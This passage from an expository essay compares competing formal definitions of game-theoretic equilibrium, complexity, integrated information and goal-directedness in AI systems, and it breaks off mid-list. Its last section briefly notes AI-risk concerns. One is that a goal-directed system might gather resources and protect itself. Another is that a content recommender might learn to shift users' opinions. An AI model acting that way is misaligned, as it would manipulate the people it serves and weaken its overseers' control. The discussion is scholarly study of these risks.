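With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left. Suppose instead that the players' priors differ and both avoid those actions, each two-thirds confident of having guessed the other's choice and winning 9 rather than losing 9. Each expects 9 × ⅔ − 9 × ⅓ = 3, which is more than the 2 available from switching to Top or Left. Both are maximizing their expected payoffs, yet each expects to win 3 from the other. Aumann thought such results too inconclusive to be useful, but that doesn't show that real players share a prior.

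Faruk Gul objected in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted 2023) that neither reading of Aumann's model supports Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of Bayesianism. If the prior describes an actual earlier time, players must then have had beliefs about their own future choices, and Bayesianism does not require those beliefs to match anyone else's. If the prior is only a way to represent what players believe now, it has no meaning of its own, and neither does the assumption that everyone shares it.

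*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) recounts Aumann's reply. Aumann proved that people have a common prior if they always have the same probabilities when they have the same information, and update them by Bayes' rule. The earlier stage can be hypothetical, as many situations in axiomatic arguments are. Hédoin considers this defense close to circular because the first condition is essentially the common prior assumption. He adds that people who seem to have the same information regularly bet against each other on sports.

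A better answer to the complaint about meaning is that, in finite models, players' current beliefs are compatible with a common prior exactly when no bet gives all of them an expected gain in every state. The players in Aumann's example fail this test because each expects to win 3. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, likewise characterize versions of the assumption without an earlier stage. These results make the assumption meaningful but not necessarily true, and it is hard to check. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that if players in a finite model agree on which states are possible, then for any chosen level, some model with a common prior matches their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. Asking about a thousand levels of belief would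 therefore not be enough to refute the assumption.

### Defenses of plain Nash equilibrium

Aumann had asked why anyone would play even a unique Nash equilibrium, since each player has a reason to do so only if the others will. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gave one set of conditions under which players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes they will do. With more players, the result also requires a common prior and common knowledge of the beliefs, although later work has weakened these requirements.

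*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) shows that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that gives every game a solution and satisfies three axioms. Consequentialism means duplicating an action changes nothing except how players divide its probability between the copies. Rationality means a player with an action that is always best must play it at least sometimes. Consistency means a solution to two games also solves any game whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs.

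As Sandomirskiy and colleagues (2025) note in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, trembling-hand perfection violates consistency. Suppose actions a and b do equally well unless the opponent makes one of two mistakes. In one game, b does better than a by 2 after the first mistake and worse by 1 after the second. In another game, these differences are reversed. Playing a is defensible in each game if the mistake that hurts b is more than twice as likely as the other. In the average of the two games, b does better by ½ after either mistake, so a is no longer defensible. A supporter of refinements can reply that this is a reason to reject consistency, because consistency combines two choices that relied on opposite assumptions about which mistake is likelier. The paper's own axioms allow refinements.

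Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, derives Nash equilibrium from four different axioms. Two concern dominant and dominated strategies, and the other two adapt standard principles about how choices should respond when options are removed or added. Agreement between results based on different axioms gives some support to the unrefined concept, but Brandl and Brandt's result assumes that players randomize independently.

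Brandl's 2026 paper shows that the axioms that had singled out Nash equilibrium no longer do so if players' choices may be correlated, because correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium satisfy them too. Brandl gets correlated equilibrium alone by strengthening the rationality axiom to forbid dominated actions and adding continuity and a condition on mixtures. The mixture condition requires that if two solutions are acceptable, tossing a coin to choose between them is acceptable too. Nash equilibrium fails this condition in Chicken, where a coin toss can decide which driver swerves but independent choices can't produce the same result. It is not yet known whether Nash and correlated equilibrium are the only concepts that satisfy all of Brandl's other axioms.

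## Measures of complexity and integrated information that disagree

The physicist Seth Lloyd once listed more than forty measures of complexity and called the list non-exhaustive. Scientists have proposed many more since, according to *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019). These measures can disagree about a string of coin flips, whereas rival definitions of equilibrium at least agree on many games.

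### Three strings and four measures

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is highest for random strings. Many scientists think that complexity should lie somewhere between order and randomness, and they have tried to define it accordingly:

- *Logical depth*, due to Charles Bennett, is a running time. Among all programs that print the string and are at most s bits longer than the shortest one, it is the time taken by the fastest.
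- *Effective complexity*, due to Lloyd and Murray Gell-Mann, is the length of a highly compressed description of the string's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Formally, it is the Kolmogorov complexity of a set of strings in which this one is typical.
- *Statistical complexity*, due to James Crutchfield and Karl Young, is the memory needed to predict the string as well as possible. It groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for what comes next, and takes the Shannon entropy of the groups.

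Here is how the four measures treat three strings of a million bits:

| Measure | All zeros | Coin flips | Binary digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | very low | about a million bits | low |
| Logical depth | low | low | higher |
| Effective complexity | low | low | low |
| Statistical complexity | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, is higher for a million recorded coin flips than for the first million digits of π. Logical depth, the running time of the fastest program within s bits of that shortest length, reverses the order. Copying out the flips takes about a million steps, but a short, simple program for π may need the square of that. Some slightly longer programs for π run faster, so its depth also depends on s.

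Effective complexity is low for all three strings. The coin flips are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes few bits to describe. The digits of π also have a short description, if we recognize them. If we don't, they look like coin flips and we use the same large set. Statistical complexity doesn't separate the digits of π from the coin flips either, if we estimate the probabilities from the string itself, because the digits pass the usual tests for randomness. It gives one bit to the string 010101…, which has two kinds of past, so it ranks that string above π.

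Some of these measures don't work as their inventors intended. Wiesner and Ladyman point out that replacing regular bits with random ones lowers both effective and statistical complexity, so both measure order instead of peaking between order and randomness. Lloyd and Heinz Pagels designed thermodynamic depth to reflect the length of a system's history, but it turned out to measure disorder.

According to *Predictability, complexity and learning*, the *true measure complexity* that Peter Grassberger introduced in 1986 is identical to statistical complexity. If we looked only at these two measures, we might conclude that physicists were converging on the concept of complexity.

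### What a measure is for

Feldman and Crutchfield's *Measures of Statistical Complexity* examines a measure whose main justification was that it is zero for both perfect order and complete randomness. The measure multiplies the Shannon entropy by the "disequilibrium", the sum of the squared differences between the actual probabilities and those of a uniform distribution. For independent coins that each land heads nine times out of ten, it gives 0.60 for three coins, 0.81 for six and about 0.0000001 for a hundred. Independent coins have no structure, so Feldman and Crutchfield would expect the measure to be zero for any number of them, or at least to double from three coins to six.

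Feldman and Crutchfield tried to fix the measure by replacing the disequilibrium with a quantity that grows in proportion to the number of coins. The new measure depended only on how random the system was, so it gave the same complexity to any two equally random systems, however different their structure. Many familiar quantities in physics, including the correlation length of some magnets, also vanish at both extremes of order and randomness, so requiring this behavior can't single out one measure. They ask anyone who proposes a measure to explain what it measures and which questions it would help answer.

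*Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"* defends a different measure against similar criticism by replying that measures of complexity have many useful roles besides capturing structure. It adds that even statistical complexity has several possible definitions for two-dimensional systems. Both replies are fair, but they support having several measures and don't support the idea that any of them measures complexity as such.

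Wiesner and Ladyman conclude that complexity is a collection of features, and they list thirteen. Five are conditions that every complex system meets: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback and openness to the environment. The other eight, which include memory, nestedness and adaptive behavior, result from these conditions, and every complex system has at least one of them. Each feature can have its own measure, so two measures that disagree may each be correct for a different feature. Gell-Mann and Lloyd also thought that capturing all our notions of complexity would require many different quantities, although they considered effective complexity the closest to ordinary usage.

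### A number for consciousness

*Integrated information theory* (IIT) is less open to this kind of pluralism. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004 to explain consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), is supposed to measure how much consciousness a physical system has. In this theory, an experience is both specific and unified, so a conscious system must carry information as a whole that its parts don't carry separately.

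Suppose two switches each copy the other's position at every step. Their present positions together reveal both previous positions, which is two bits of information. Each switch by itself reveals nothing about its own past, so the whole exceeds the sum of its parts by two bits. If each switch instead copies itself, the whole still carries two bits, but each switch carries one bit about its own past, so the difference is zero.

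The measure has changed a great deal since 2004. Version 2.0 (2008) divided a system where the division loses the least information, then compared what the whole system's state reveals about its past with what the parts reveal. Version 3.0 (2014) considered effects as well as causes, examined every subset of the system, and used a different distance between probability distributions. Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, counted at least three earlier measures called φ and proposed another, called ψ.

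*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that appeared in a journal the next year, uses two quantities. The first, φₛ, determines which set of units is conscious. In one example with three units, one pair has a φₛ of 0.17 and all three together have 0.13, so the pair counts as a conscious system and the trio doesn't. The second, Φ, is now the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects that the system's subsets specify, and in the overlaps between them. Φ corresponds to the amount of consciousness, and the structure of those causes, effects and overlaps corresponds to what the experience is like.

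Others have proposed variants that are easier to calculate. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classified possible measures by how they divide the system (5 options), which probability distributions they compare (12) and how they measure the difference between those distributions (7), which gives 420 combinations. Only a handful had the few attractive properties he required, and some of those turned out to be identical.

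### Six measures on the same networks

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures on simulated networks. The simplest network has two nodes, and each node's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both nodes' current values, plus random noise. Mediano and colleagues made the noise in the two nodes more and more alike, which makes the nodes' values move together more without increasing the nodes' influence on each other.

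| Measure | What it tries to capture | As the noise becomes more alike |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Information lost by splitting the system | falls below zero |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting it | rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy (Griffith's ψ) | Information about the future that the parts can't supply separately | falls to zero |
| Decoder-based Φ | Accuracy lost in inferring the past if one ignores links between parts | falls to zero |
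| Geometric Φ | Distance from the nearest system without those links | stays the same |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between nodes | falls to zero |

When the correlation between the two noises rises from 0 to 0.9, whole-minus-sum Φ falls from 0.12 bits to −0.65, while stochastic interaction rises from 0.30 to 1.24. Both measures extend the Φ of version 2.0, which can be written either as information lost or as uncertainty gained. The two expressions are equal if all past states are equally likely, but with the frequencies that actually occur, they differ by the amount of correlation between the parts. The two definitions stopped being equivalent when they were applied more widely, as happens when equivalent definitions of a regular triangle are extended to four-sided figures.

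The measures agreed better about networks of eight nodes. All six ranked a fully connected network last among six designs, and four ranked a one-way ring first. But the ring's lead depended on the overall coupling strength. At a lower strength, it was beaten by two designs that had been optimized for high whole-minus-sum Φ. The measures disagreed again on random networks, where more similar noise raised decoder-based Φ but lowered synergy and causal density.

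Mediano and colleagues concluded that synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density best reflect a balance between integration and independence. They also warned against treating any of the six measures as an approximation to the official Φ, which is based on what could have caused a state instead of what usually precedes it. So their results are evidence against using the measures interchangeably, but they don't refute IIT.

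### One system with 83 values of Φ

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, followed the official definition of Φ in version 3.0 of the theory exactly and found that it often gives many values of Φ for one system. For each part of a system, the calculation finds the set of elements whose past that part constrains most irreducibly, then uses that set's score and probability distribution in later steps. If several sets tie for the highest score, their distributions still differ, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

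Integrated information theory can give more than one value of Φ for the same system, even one as small as an AND gate and an OR gate connected to each other. In a simplified version of the calculation, choosing both gates at a tie gives 5/36, and choosing only one gives 5/72. The full calculation has 83 possible results, including zero, so the theory implies both that the pair is conscious and that it isn't. For a three-node model of the cell cycle in yeast, Hanson and Walker found 244 values between 0 and 0.83; the published value was 0.09. Of ten published systems they checked, only one had a unique Φ.

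The suggestion in version 3.0 was to choose the largest of the tied sets, while *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) proposed the smallest. Neither rule resolves every tie, because tied sets can be the same size. Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more of a problem in larger systems, but this argument is weak because they count at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability over n states. For n = 10 there are 92,378 ways, not 100. Version 4.0 has since changed the calculation, so the figure of 83 doesn't apply to it.

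Barrett and Mediano (2019) raised a more general problem in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*. Version 3.0 needs a distance between states, but there is no natural choice for units with more than two states. The distance between the states (0, 0) and (3, 4), for example, could be 7 (adding the differences), 5 (the straight line) or 4 (the larger difference). Phi is supposed to exist independently of any observer, so it can't depend on which distance a researcher prefers.

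### Whether the axioms determine the measure

Defenders of IIT reply that they don't choose the measure freely. They start from what they consider undeniable about any experience: it exists, it exists for itself, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They translate each of these axioms into a requirement on physical systems. Albantakis and colleagues introduce a new measure of difference that they describe as "uniquely consistent" with these requirements. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) still calls the theory a work in progress.

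If the axioms determined Φ, that would be better than agreement between several measures, because it would tie one measure directly to the concept, as Turing's analysis did for computability. But most of the critics don't accept that they do. Scott Aaronson asked why Φ needed so many upgrades if the axioms had determined it. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, found no justification for the principle that only one of several overlapping systems can be conscious. Hanson and Walker doubt that facts about what experience is like could ever justify choosing one distance function over another.

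A uniqueness theorem doesn't remove this last doubt, because its result depends on the conditions chosen, as with Shannon's entropy and Rényi's alternatives. Proving that only one measure meets certain mathematical conditions leaves open whether "experience is specific" implies those conditions. Work on this continues. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), on adversarial comparisons of theories of consciousness, cites a "transcendental deduction" of IIT meant to connect the theory's axioms to its physical requirements.

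### The conscious grid

In 2014 Aaronson criticized integrated information theory in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* by examining the Φ it assigns to simple systems. An expander is a network in which every sizable group of nodes has many links to the rest, so cutting it in two always severs many connections. A large enough expander made of simple logic gates would have a far higher Φ than a human brain, even though it only does something like correcting errors on a disc.

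Tononi replied with an essay titled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider". He accepted that such networks are conscious and added that an ordinary square grid of gates would be too. He argued that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, because we are aware of many locations and how they relate to one another, and that a grid has the causal structure to create this experience. He thought a theory should be tested against facts about the brain rather than common sense, which science has often overturned. For example, IIT explains why people can remain conscious after losing their cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons but few connections between its modules.

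In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson answered that clear cases give a word its meaning. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, it isn't measuring temperature. He also noticed that Tononi treats it as a known fact that the cerebellum isn't conscious, but won't let anyone do the same for a grid. A million gates in a square have a Φ on the order of a thousand, while a million in a line have almost none, even though looking at a rope also involves an awareness of locations and their order.

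Aaronson's point about the cerebellum is strong, because defenders of IIT can't count intuitive cases only when those cases favor the theory. His thermometer analogy is less convincing, because anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, but nobody can check from the inside whether a grid has experiences.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, offer a new defense of the theory. An inactive grid may have a high Φ, but its state never changes, and it would experience only empty space. They suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, such as the average Φ, how much the contents vary over time, and how complex their structure is, which is much how Wiesner and Ladyman treat complexity. The grid would score high only on the first. This makes the grid's high Φ less of a problem for the theory, but it gives up much of what made Φ distinctive.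 Barrett and colleagues admit that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures, and they doubt that IIT could cover self-awareness or the capacity to suffer.

They also conclude that Φ is still undefined for real physical systems. Calculating it requires the present state to determine the probabilities of the next one, at every possible level of description. Suppose someone takes random steps left and right, and we record only which side of a line they are on. Their chance of being on the same side after the next step depends on their distance from the line, which we haven't recorded. Descriptions of the brain usually have the same problem. Nobody has computed or approximated Φ for a brain, since an undefined number can't be approximated.

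The measurements that people cite in support of IIT are therefore proxies. The best known is the *perturbational complexity index*. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anesthesia than in waking rest, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. These results support the idea that consciousness involves both integration and variety, but other theories can explain them too, and they give no reason to prefer one formula for Φ over another.

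### What the disagreement proves

Disagreement between definitions is in one respect more conclusive than agreement, because two definitions that classify the same thing differently can't both be right about it. If complexity is one thing, at most one of the four measures in the first table can correctly rank the three strings by complexity.

Disagreement among these measures doesn't show that there is no single concept to find. Primitive recursiveness and Turing computability also disagree, but the Ackermann function gave logicians a clear reason to reject primitive recursiveness as a definition of computability. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, notes that researchers have no basic consensus on what complexity is. Without one, they have few cases that could rule out a definition in the same way. For example, Kolmogorov complexity gives random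 coin flips a high score. People who think coin flips are obviously not complex will reject it as a definition, but the score is correct if the aim is to measure randomness.

Measures of complexity probably disagree because the word "complexity" covers several properties. Memory, disorder and length of history can vary separately, and a scientist can say which matters for a given question. Some of the disagreement about integrated information has the same explanation, since a measure of how neurons work together doesn't have to be a measure of consciousness. But much of it comes from choices that the informal idea of a whole exceeding its parts leaves open, such as where to cut the system, which past states to consider possible and how to measure distance. Variation caused by these choices is evidence about the formulas, but weak evidence about whether consciousness is one thing or many.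 There could be a definite fact about whether a patient under anesthesia is conscious even if every version of Φ so far is wrong.

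## How far definitions of optimization and goal-directedness agree

Most people would say that a chess program is trying to win and that a ball rolling downhill isn't trying to do anything. Researchers have proposed many definitions of optimization, goal-directedness and agency to make this difference precise, but the definitions disagree about where it lies. Many of the definitions come from people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. They worry that a capable system with a goal will behave badly in situations its designers didn't anticipate, or will gather resources and protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal. Some want engineers to build systems without goals, which requires a way to tell whether a system has any.

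*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a safety argument that depends on this. Earlier work had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from data on how people reacted to past recommendations. If people became easier to influence, the model's predictions would change, and the recommender would learn to recommend different things. The recommender may therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

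### Three measures of optimization

Suppose a ball can start anywhere in a bowl, and friction always brings it to rest at the bottom. We divide the bowl's surface into 1,024 cells of equal area, one of which is the bottom.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed measuring optimization by how rarely chance would produce an outcome at least as good:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

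The score is 10 bits for someone who wants the ball to be low, because only one cell in 1,024 is as good as the bottom, and 0 for someone who wants it to be high, because every cell is at least as good. The score also depends on the baseline. The first person's score is 10 bits if all cells are equally likely, but close to 0 if the baseline includes gravity, because the ball is then almost certain to end up at the bottom. The baseline should presumably be what would happen without the optimizer, but for a ball in a bowl it is unclear what to remove.

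In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to anyone's preferences. It is a system that moves from any point in a broad basin of configurations to a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies. So does a computer that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting an estimate, because it will reach the same answer even if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify, since moving one of them changes where they all stop. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring spilled water back, so its basin is no larger than its target.

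Flint's definition applies to whole systems and doesn't identify which part does the optimizing. He discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle that Yudkowsky's definition might count a person's liver as an optimizer of their bank balance, because people can't earn money without a liver. Flint replies that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion about the liver, but people who worry about an AI system usually want to know which part to watch.

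Alex Altair has worked on an account based on entropy. In its simplest form, a system optimizes when the entropy of its possible states falls, so that it takes fewer bits to specify which state it is in. For example, if a ball is equally likely to start in any of 1,024 cells and always ends in the same one, the entropy of its position falls from 10 bits to 0.

All three accounts can give the same number for the ball, since Flint's basin is 1,024 times as large as the target and log₂ 1,024 is 10. But this is another favorable example, like the ideal gas for entropy. If the ball always starts in the same cell near the rim, its entropy is 0 throughout, though Yudkowsky's score is still 10 bits. If we include the heat from friction, the total entropy rises. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one gets about 20 bits from Yudkowsky's formula but has no tendency to win again, so Flint's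 definition doesn't apply. The size of the target also depends on how we measure it. In a cone-shaped bowl, the lowest 1/1,024 of the surface takes up 1/32 of the height, so dividing the bowl by height instead of area gives 5 bits instead of 10.

### Goals as explanations of behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance*, in which we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe by its goal. The network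 that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" already predicts a lot.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a probability:

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over a set of possible agents, and D is the same average over a set of possible devices. Each agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, while each device follows a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. The formula gives agents and devices equal weight before any behavior is observed.

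They tested it on a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and the devices reacted only to their last move and the cell in front of them. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds were hundreds of millions to 1 that it was a device. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of an agent if agents could change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device if each agent had to keep one goal.

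Kenton and colleagues object that this method relies only on what a system actually does. A rock that happened to be the right size to block a pipe would look as if it were optimizing for a blocked pipe. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe became wider.

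Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. A further experiment can test whether the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenters make its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, and if the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only for the cheese.

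MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For each level of success at a goal, they find the most random behavior that achieves it. They then ask how much better the best of these models predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision with n options, the score is

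MEG = max E[log q(action) − log(1/n)]

where q ranges over these models and E is the average over what the system actually does. For several decisions, the terms add up. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. One that always goes toward it scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. So does one that always avoids the cheese, because its behavior is equally unlikely to be an accident.

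If the goal is unknown, researchers can search for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a simulated world in which an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach. The score for the best goal their search found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the goal it had been given.

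### An account from biology

Some biologists and philosophers think that all these definitions leave out where goals come from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to a preferred state is not enough for agency, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all do something similar. The cell differs from the others because it continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going. Its goals come from its own need to survive, whereas a thermostat gets its purpose from a user or designer.

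López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish self-maintenance from agency, which they think also requires an organism to anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its environment accordingly. They do not claim that self-maintenance perfectly separates organisms from machines. But on their account, a thermostat that has no influence on its own survival has no goals of its own, no matter how well its user's goal predicts its behavior.

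### The same three systems

We can compare the definitions by applying each to the ball, a thermostat and a chess program. Suppose the thermostat keeps a room within half a degree of 20°C, and that without it every temperature from 0 to 40°C would be equally likely. Suppose the chess program is a trained network that no longer learns, and that it beats a certain opponent. A player making random moves would beat the same opponent once in a million games.

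| Definition | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Chess program | The verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 10 bits | 5.3 bits | 20 bits | goal, baseline |
| Flint's optimizing system | yes | yes, together with the heater and room | yes, together with a weaker opponent | boundary, measure of size |
| Fall in entropy | 10 bits | 5.3 bits | depends on what we track | boundary, baseline |
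| Dennett's intentional stance | no | borderline | yes | what helps the observer |
| Orseau and colleagues | device | nearly a tie | agent | possible goals, baseline |
| Kenton and colleagues | no | no, but yes with its designers | no, but yes with its training | boundary, choice of variables |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 (maximum) | 0.69 (maximum) | up to 3.4 per move | goal, baseline, choice of variables |
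| López-Díaz and Gershenson | no | no | no | whose purpose counts |

A chess game always starts from the same position but can end in many different ones, so the entropy of the position on the board rises from 0. But the entropy of the result falls, because the program nearly always wins. The figure of 3.4 is ln 30, for a typical position with 30 legal moves.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that made it. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. The chess network is similar, because it would keep playing the same moves under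 new rules until someone retrained it. A program that looks ahead using an explicit list of rules might adapt as soon as someone edited the list, if we count the edit as informing the program.

If we treat the direction the ball rolls as a choice and reaching the bottom as the goal, the ball has the same causal diagram as the mouse. It always rolls the right way, so it gets the highest possible MEG score, 0.69. Orseau and colleagues would call it a device, because they compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule, while MEG compares it with random behavior. Both definitions formalize Dennett's idea, but they give different results for the ball because they use different baselines.

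### What theorems connect the definitions

Some connections between the definitions are easy to prove. For example, if a system reliably reaches outcomes that someone prefers to all others, and those outcomes make up a share s of the possibilities, Yudkowsky's formula gives the system at least −log₂ s bits. The converse is false, because a lottery winner also gets a high score from the formula but can't win reliably.

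Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can convert between two descriptions of a system without losing anything. One description records the results of experiments, showing which parts of the system adapt to which changes. The other is a diagram from game theory that labels decisions and goals. However, the same people designed both descriptions to match. They also assume that agents always choose the best available action and, roughly, that nothing except a decision adapts for the sake of its consequences. The theorem shows that their test for agents finds those of standard decision theory, but not that those are the only agents. When a human and a robot share a goal, which breaks one of the assumptions, the algorithm wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

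MacDermott and colleagues point out a disagreement between this test and MEG. Kenton's test requires a modeler to mark some variables as *mechanisms*, which determine how other variables behave. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only in the version with them, while MEG gives both versions the same score. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the test and MEG, so even if the test and MEG had agreed, they would not have been very independent.

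The best-known recent theorem, from Richens and colleagues' *General agents contain world models* (2025), is that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times". A competent agent will choose the second goal when k is well below 70 and the first when k is well above 70, so the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability. Longer goals give better estimates, and the error shrinks as 1/√n for goals of depth n.

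The original theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and extends the result to less general agents. The meaning of the conclusion is less clear. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that *world model* is still a "surprisingly ambiguous" term, used for video generators, simulators and several other things. In the theorem, it means that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities, whether or not the agent consults an explicit map of the environment.

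In an older result of similar form, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more widely applicable version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This is how Virgo and colleagues explain systems that regulate something without any apparent model.

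Neither theorem provides confluence, because each proves an implication in only one direction. A weather forecasting program contains a model of its environment but doesn't pursue goals in it, so having a world model can't be equivalent to being an agent. One-way implications are common between concepts that clearly differ. For example, all squares are rectangles, and all primitive recursive functions are computable. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also requires an agent to be able to pursue a wide range of goals, which excludes a chess program that can only play to win.

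In biology, López-Díaz and Gershenson treat three notions of a self-producing system, from different traditions, as descriptions of the same property. One concerns causes that an organism produces for itself, another the constraints it maintains, and the third the symbols that help build the machinery that reads them. They support this with a philosophical argument rather than an equivalence theorem.

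### Measuring language models

Language models show how much the choice of variables matters. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. If a system always gives the same response to the same input, its output perfectly fits the goal of producing exactly that output.

Everitt and other colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by giving language models explicit goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this method first measures a model's relevant abilities separately, then works out how well a system with those abilities could do on the whole task. If a model's abilities should let it score 80 points but it scores only 60, it has apparently not used all of its abilities to pursue the goal. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind,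 OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts meant to motivate the model had only a moderate effect.

Everitt's measure can rank systems differently from MEG. A weak model that uses all of its limited ability gets the highest score on Everitt's measure, but its actions may look almost random, which would give it a low MEG score. A strong model that uses only part of its ability could score higher on MEG and lower on Everitt's measure. Everitt's measure also works only for stated goals, while AI risk researchers are especially concerned about goals that nobody intended a model to have.

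Looking inside a system might reveal such goals. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Their examples were networks trained with sparse or dense rewards, and they treated sparse rewards, which arrive only occasionally, as a sign of goal-directedness. A classifier trained this way is only as good as the assumption behind its labels, so it can't be used to test whether that assumption captures the concept.

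### Is agency relative to a frame?

One explanation for all this disagreement is that there is no fact to agree on until someone makes certain choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency requires a *reference frame* made up of four choices:

- where the system ends and its environment begins, for example whether a stick is part of the person using it
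- which causal variables to use when deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, since one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock
- which changes in behavior count as adapting

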